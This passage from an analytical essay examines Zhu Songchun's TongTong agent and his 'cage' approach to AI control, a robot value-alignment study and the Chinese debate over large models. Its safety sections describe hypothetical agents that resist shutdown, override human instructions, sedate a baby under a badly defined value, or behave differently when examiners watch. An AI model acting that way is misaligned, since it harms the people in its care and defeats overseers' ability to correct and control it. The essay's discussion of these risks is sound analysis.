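He explained the last part to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, known for his work on keeping AI under human control. On a panel at SafeAI 2023, Russell asked how humans could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu replied that people could gradually loosen the limits on an agent's abilities and values, as they do with robots: "initially, we confine them in a 'cage' and slowly increase their permission". He pointed out that self-driving vehicles already operate on specific roads. He said agents that proved safe and controllable could have more freedom,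 and that people could control them better if they could represent the agents' architecture explicitly and understand how it works.

*The Tong Test*, which Zhu co-wrote with Peng and others, calls it "essential" to design systems independent of the value-driven agent to regulate the tasks the agent sets itself and constrain its behaviour. The paper therefore does not treat built-in values as enough for safety. The brochure's plans for a Beijing laboratory on AI safety and standards similarly combine value modelling with external supervision and legal rules for the behaviour of robots.

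Zhu, BIGAI's director, is much less worried about human extinction. At WAIC in July 2026, he said that warnings of extinction were to a considerable extent marketing by AI start-ups, because a technology that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful and attracts investment. His main example was Anthropic, which he accused of withholding its Mythos 5 model as too dangerous while preparing to sell shares. He added that safety and regulation still matter.

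Companies may well profit from sounding dangerous, but their warnings can still be true. Zhu's argument is about the motives of the people who give the warnings, and checking whether those people are right would require examining the models. He also can't easily dismiss the general worry, since the *Science* feature itself says AGI may act against humanity's interests.

In the last part of the speech, Zhu discusses how society will change and how people will work alongside agents, and asks what it means to be human in such a world. BIGAI's brochure is more concrete about part of this. BIGAI wants TongTong to become a member of society, with defined limits to the responsibilities, powers and interests of general agents, and it plans to simulate societies of up to 10¹⁰ biological, digital and mechanical members. Researchers could then try out rules before people have to live under them, provided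 that the simulated people behave like real ones.

### Robots that learned what a commander wanted

The best published evidence for any part of the proposal is *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Luyao Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a *Science Robotics* paper that predates ChatGPT and has Zhu as its last author. It tested whether robots could work out a person's values during a shared task, and whether the person could tell what the robots had understood.

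The task was a computer game with one human commander and three robot scouts. The scouts had to find a safe path from one corner of a 20-by-20 map to the opposite corner. Their four other goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. Before each game, the researchers gave the commander one of seven sets of weights for these goals, each adding up to 100%. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and the last gave weight to every goal except collecting gold. The robots did not know which set the commander had.

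In each round, every scout proposed a move and explained it, and the commander accepted or rejected each proposal. The scouts assumed that the commander was more likely to accept a plan that fit the weights, so a rejected detour for gold suggested that gold mattered little. They also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, so they considered why the commander had chosen that combination of three yes-or-no answers over the seven others. They then planned their next moves using the weights that made the answers most likely.

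Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups, which received different kinds of explanation. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) reports that the robots' estimate matched the commander's values as early as 25% of the way into the game, which would be after about four or five of the 18 rounds of feedback in an average game. The commanders had an accurate idea of the robots' values about halfway through. Some explanations helped people work with the robots without improving their sense of how well the robots had understood them.

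Others can check this result, unlike TongTong's age, because Yixin Zhu's *XAI* links to the code and data. Later work extended the idea. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) found in simulations that matching a person's values matters for trust when the task is risky. In a study with people, adapting to each person in real time helped when the robot had no good initial estimate of that person's values. BIGAI's *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) studies household robots that use language models and have to respect both physical limits and people's preferences.

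The 2022 scout robots show that a machine can quickly learn four weights from a cooperative person. Outside the game, people aren't given their values as four percentages. They may not know what their values are, and they may disagree with one another. The scouts also had no values of their own. When the commander rejected a plan, they treated the rejection as information about what they should want, but an agent with fixed values might treat it as an obstacle.

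### When the written values are wrong

Yuan and colleagues open their paper by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...".

The crying baby shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the designers defined care as reducing the amount of crying in the flat, and the agent finds a bottle of sedative. The drug works faster than comforting, so it scores 10 for care, and 3 for fun because it leaves time to play. Its weighted total is 5.9, against 4.8 for comforting the baby. If the designers had defined care as the baby's health, the sedative would have scored −10 for care and −4.1 in total. The agent uses the same weights and calculates correctly in both cases.

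Zhu answers that people can read and correct an explicit system. This is an advantage over a language model, in which no single number represents how much it cares about babies. But an inspector who reads "care: 0.5" would find nothing wrong here, because the error is in what counts as care. In a working agent, the judgement of what counts as care may come from a neural network, which is hard to read. TongTong combines neural networks with probability and symbolic logic, according to the brochure, and Peng and colleagues allow values to be "explicit, implicit, or mixed". As an agent learns more of its values from human feedback, its designers can rely less on having written them down.

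The cage helps if the error appears while the agent is still inside it. In a flat with no medicine, the badly defined agent would comfort the baby every time and pass its tests. The fault would appear only after someone gave the agent more freedom. Releasing it gradually is still better than releasing it all at once, because each step adds fewer surprises, but this works best when a mistake at the next step is small enough to undo.

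### Would the agent accept its limits?

An agent can resist being switched off without fearing death. In the example, a switched-off agent can't comfort anyone, so switching off scores 0 and almost anything else scores more. The designers could add a strong value for obeying when a person says stop, but they would then have to decide whom the agent should obey, and when.

Peng and colleagues complicate this by asking whether an AGI should loyally obey a small child who wants sharp scissors. It clearly should not. But an agent that can refuse for the child's own good is judging when a human instruction is mistaken, and it could make the same judgement about an adult who wants to switch it off. Zhu's comparison with self-driving vehicles doesn't cover this case, because a self-driving car only chooses the route to its passenger's destination, whereas TongTong is supposed to choose its own goals.

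The independent control systems in *The Tong Test* are the most promising answer. They can enforce a simple rule, such as keeping the agent away from medicine, without understanding babies. But simple rules become harder to write as the agent takes on more tasks, and an agent meant for unlimited tasks will meet situations that no rule covers. Peng and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to give agents values.

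### Human-like, but kind?

The *Science* feature concedes that human-like behaviour carries risks because not all humans are benevolent. Zhu's answer is a "mutual theory of mind", which would let the agent follow the golden rule. The Chinese version of the feature gives the rule in its Confucian form: do not do to others what you would not want done to yourself.

An agent that understands people can use that understanding to help them or to deceive them. If it understood its examiners well enough, it could behave differently when they were watching, which would also weaken the cage. The golden rule doesn't fully suit machines either. If an agent wouldn't mind being locked in a cupboard for a week, the rule alone gives it no reason not to do that to a person. The agent would have to find out what the person wants and care about it, so the rule depends on the values it was supposed to secure.

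In his 2025 ICLR talk, Zhu went further and presented morality and social norms as emerging from the CUV framework and as a solution to AGI safety. He asks for the mechanism when others say that general intelligence will emerge from larger models. His own claim also needs a mechanism, which the framework's equations do not provide.

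## How have his talks been received in China?

Zhu's talks cover politics and money as well as technology, and people can follow those parts without knowing computer science. He argues that China has accepted an American account of AI, that investors have paid too much for it, and that Chinese researchers should think for themselves.

### Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington

In his WAIC speech of July 2026, Zhu traced the American account to about 2016, when US politics turned from globalisation to "America First". He said the United States wanted a strategic anchor for its rivalry with China and settled on AGI. In his account, Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington have since been a "trio" (三重奏). Technology companies need funding, investors need somewhere to invest, and the government needs a lead over China, so all three gain when people believe AGI is near. Sovereign wealth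 funds and pension funds then pay for American data centres, power grids and chip plants.

Zhu told Yuan in January 2025 that if everyone believes data, computing power and chips are insurmountable barriers, companies outside the United States lose confidence and invest cautiously, while capital flows to the United States and widens the gap. He called "independence of thought" (思想自主) the precondition for innovation. Xiaojing reports that at WAIC he complained about AI news arriving from America and Chinese hosts then inviting American experts to explain it again. He also mocked investors' "Musk faith", saying that 80% of what Elon Musk talks about has not happened.

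Nine days after the January 2025 speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. R1 supported Zhu's view that the barriers were lower than people thought, but it was a large language model, the kind of system he wanted China to stop copying. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, writing in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, estimated that Chinese AI companies spend about a tenth as much as the American giants and charge about 1% of the price for models that perform nearly as well. Chinese companies can evidently build large language models without following the American business plan.

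Zhu's account of American policy needs some correction. He said that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off overseas users of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), more than two weeks before Zhu spoke, and access was due to return on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The episode still supports his main point, because foreign companies that relied on these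 models lost them without warning.

### Is it a bubble?

Zhu told Xiaojing that a bubble forms when investors pay too much, too early, for what an immature technology may be worth later. He said AI companies' revenue does not cover their rising costs. At WAIC he said that AI had not yet reached large-scale industrial use, and he took that summer's turmoil in technology shares as confirmation of his earlier warnings.

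Some of the evidence supports him. Xiaojing reports that by the time of the interview, spending on AI was straining the American technology giants' free cash flow (the money left after investment), SpaceX's shares had fallen below their issue price, and Meta was discussing how to sell its spare computing power. The American economy and stock market also depend heavily on the boom. According to Allison, AI data centres account for half of all business investment in the United States, and AI companies made up more than 40% of the stock market's value even before SpaceX listed in June 2026.

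However, Zhu's claim that revenue does not cover costs is too sweeping. The companies behind the boom were still reporting strong profits in October 2026, as the Chinese site Huxiu noted, although a growing share of the investment depended on borrowing.

Several people with no stake in Zhu's theory also see a bubble. In an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Huxiu published in translation, the investor Ruchir Sharma described circular financing, in which technology giants invest in AI companies that spend the money on the giants' services and so raise the giants' revenue. He expects hidden debts, such as off-balance-sheet leases, to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years, and thinks rising interest rates could end the boom. In China, the commentator Yang Yanqing argued in June 2026 that the AGI bubble would run into physical limits and end.

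Sharma also points out that AI has spread faster than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution, and he expects the technology to outlast a crash. A bubble therefore wouldn't show that Zhu's technical argument is right, since investors overpaid for internet companies in 1999 and the internet still lasted. Zhu accepts the comparison. He told Xiaojing that companies with real technology survived that crash and that the same may happen in AI.

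He also concludes that Washington tolerates the bubble because the data centres and the talent will stay in America after it bursts, as the fibre-optic network did after 2000. Buildings and power lines will last, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas fibre from 1999 can still carry traffic. Allison expects a crash to hurt the United States badly, perhaps more than those of 2000 and 2008, and to upset its defence plans. A country may also benefit from what a bubble leaves behind without anyone having planned it.

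### Official support

Zhu sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members propose policies but do not make law. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he proposed that China give AGI the same status as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced its first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him comparing AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He said China would hold the "ace in the hole" of international competition if it built a truly general agent first. He cited Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and asked for nationally planned clusters of research, industry and investment funds.

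In 2026 Zhu criticised Washington for treating AGI as a strategic weapon and using the race to attract money. That criticism is awkward because in 2023 he had described AGI as a strategic weapon himself and asked Beijing for money to win the race.

He was also competing with people who wanted the state to back large models. At the same annual political meetings, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called for a Chinese version of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform for training large models.

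The authorities have supported Zhu's approach, but as a hedge alongside their support for large models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a plan that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. Four items in the plan's technology section cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware for large models. A fifth calls for "new paths" to general AI, including a unified theoretical framework, testing standards and programming languages. This fifth item closely resembles BIGAI's work, perhaps because of Zhu's influence or just because the city was already backing the institute. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, likewise said that China must explore several routes.

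### Scientists who share his doubts

Hannas and colleagues collected statements from other senior Chinese scientists who, like Zhu, doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. The scientists disagree, however, about what to do with the models.

| Scientist | Objection | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, founder of the model company Zhipu | scaling has far to go but guarantees nothing | connect models to the physical world and learn from the brain |
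| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | models compute inefficiently and do not truly understand the physical world | combine them with physical principles and structured knowledge |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | artificial networks lack the brain's varied cells and modular structure | embodiment, and learning rules closer to biology |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | only systems that mirror the brain will be meaningful and beneficial | networks of neurons that communicate in timed pulses |

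Many scientists agree with Zhu that scaling alone is not enough, but far fewer support his alternative. Tang and Zhang Yaqin want to add something to language models, and Xu and Pu also see embodiment as a way for the models to grow toward general AI. Only some of the scientists are as dismissive of large models as Zhu. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, said that hyping large models and thinking only about adding parameters will not achieve true intelligence. Zeng also wants to start from a different design, but would copy the brain's circuits, whereas Zhu starts from values and a mathematical framework.

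The CSET report can't show how common these doubts are, because Hannas and colleagues set out to find examples of them. They reviewed 63 papers and picked 24 that address the models' shortcomings. They also use the evidence to argue that the US government should fund alternatives, and their case is stronger if Chinese scientists seem to be ahead in looking for alternatives. Some of the complaints are also dated. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed weak logical reasoning among the models' major flaws before models began proving research conjectures.

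### Huang Tiejun's answer

The most direct reply comes from Zhu's colleague Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues listed Huang as vice dean of the Peking University institute where Zhu is dean. They also counted him among the doubters, because he had named models trained on big data, embodied models and brain emulation as three routes to general AI. In a 2026 interview, available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that the path had been found.

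Huang means next-token prediction, the basic training method of language models. His team's model Emu3, described in a *Nature* paper in February 2026, applies the method to pictures, video and robot movements as well as text. A program first converts all of these into tokens. One network then learns to predict the next token of any kind, including a robot's next movement. Huang says a version of Emu3 matched models designed for robots on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm carries out a series of instructions.

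He thinks the method works because all intelligence uses the past to infer the future, as an animal does when it decides whether to flee. He rejects the idea that scaling is near its limit. He argues that only language data is running out, and that developers could still train models on physical interactions, scientific experiments and measurements of molecules.

Emu3 weakens Zhu's objection that these models connect words only to other words. It doesn't meet his demand that an agent set its own tasks, because the robot arm still needs an instruction. Huang avoids that demand by defining AGI differently. He thinks AGI already exists to some extent if the term means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, but he considers the question open if it requires self-awareness.

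Zhu and Huang also disagree about whether theory should come first. Zhu divides innovation in AGI into five levels, from philosophy through mathematical frameworks and models to algorithms and execution, and complains that the industry works mostly on the last two. Huang calls the demand for an explanation first "a typical bookish mindset", and points out that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics. Huang's point about invention is fair, and TongTong's published results lag behind its theory. But the analogy is weaker for AGI, because researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas anyone could see that the Wrights' aeroplane flew.

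Waiting for the theory is also riskier if machines may escape human control. At BAAI's conference in June 2026, Huang repeated a timetable for AGI (环球网, 2026). He said that AI is already passing people in cognition, and that around 2035 embodied systems will also surpass them physically and be beyond human control. In the later stages of his timetable, machines become conscious and then self-aware, and humans may become an inferior species. Someone who expects this has a strong reason to want the principles before 2035. Huang's warning also fits badly with Zhu's view that talk of extinction is largely marketing by start-ups, since BAAI is a research institute with no shares to sell.

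### Companies and the press

Chinese companies mostly reply that large models work. Xiaojing reports that the leading ones regard them as the most efficient tool and the best route to revenue for now, not as the end point of AGI. They have also built products and customer bases around the models and do not want to give up that advantage. On this view, a company could agree with Zhu about AGI and still have no reason to change its plans.

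BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang went further in defending scaling. On a March 2024 panel, translated in Bit Wise's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), he said that people who expect scaling to hit its limits soon are "not real practitioners". He had been impressed that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had learned from video to keep a car on the right-hand side of the road without being given the rule. When the moderator objected that this was imitation, Zhang cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he could not understand what he could not create. The remark gives Zhang little support, because it does not follow that whoever can create a thing understands it. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, was more cautious. He thought large models were the right direction and had not reached their limits, but that some aspects of human intelligence might remain beyond them.

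The press has given Zhu a lot of coverage. The science outlet The Intellectual (知识分子) published his WAIC speech and, in an editor's note, called his criticism of the bubble far-sighted. It has also covered the other side at length, interviewing Huang and hosting Zhang's panel.

Xiaojing's article for Tencent Technology is more sceptical. Xiaojing presents Zhu as one of the most persistent critics of the large-model story and thinks events are partly proving him right. But TongTong has not yet become a working business, and Xiaojing asks whether Zhu's approach shows foresight or is a still unproven academic bet. The question is reasonable, though Tencent's news service is not disinterested, since Tencent develops large models itself.

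The doubt about TongTong comes from Xiaojing and an unnamed "industry". In the interview, Huang defends large models without mentioning the agent, and Zhang and Li likewise argued about scaling. A detailed Chinese critique of TongTong would need access to the agent or full results from its tests, which foreign researchers also lack.

### Students and a chip company

Zhu leads the "Tong class" (通班), an experimental class in general AI that Peking University and Tsinghua University run together. He told state television in July 2026 that it attracts some of the country's top scorers in the college entrance exam. According to ITHome, he once had to persuade students to join but no longer does. The class's popularity is a sign of his standing, but ambitious students would probably compete for an AI course at these two universities regardless of its director's views on language models.

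Investors have also backed him. In April 2026 Zhu started a chip company, Tongxin Zhineng (通芯智能), which announced on 12 November that it had raised several hundred million yuan. Its chairman and chief executive is Wang Haiyang, who previously led chip architecture work at the processor maker Hygon. TMTPost reports that the investors include a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni, BIGAI, and BIGAI's associated company DarkMatter AI, so part of the money comes from organizations linked to Zhu. The company planned to test a prototype in early December on reprogrammable chips, which let engineers try out a design before they manufacture it.

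According to National Business Daily, the company wants to replace the graphics chip with a "native AGI architecture" that would serve large models in data centres, world models (which predict how surroundings change) and robots. Selling chips for large models is consistent with Zhu's view that they don't lead to AGI, since he has always granted that they are useful tools, but it gives him a commercial interest in the growth of large models. He has also complained that companies use the term AGI to raise money, yet his own company put the term in the name of its chip design before making a chip.

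Each side has a financial reason to prefer its own answer. If large models are enough for general AI, the companies that have built their businesses on them can expect a return, and BAAI was right to put its effort into Emu3. BIGAI has a stronger claim to public money if other research is needed, which Zhu says may take five or ten years. He complained to Xiaojing that investors prefer projects they can package and sell quickly, which leaves such long-term research short of support.
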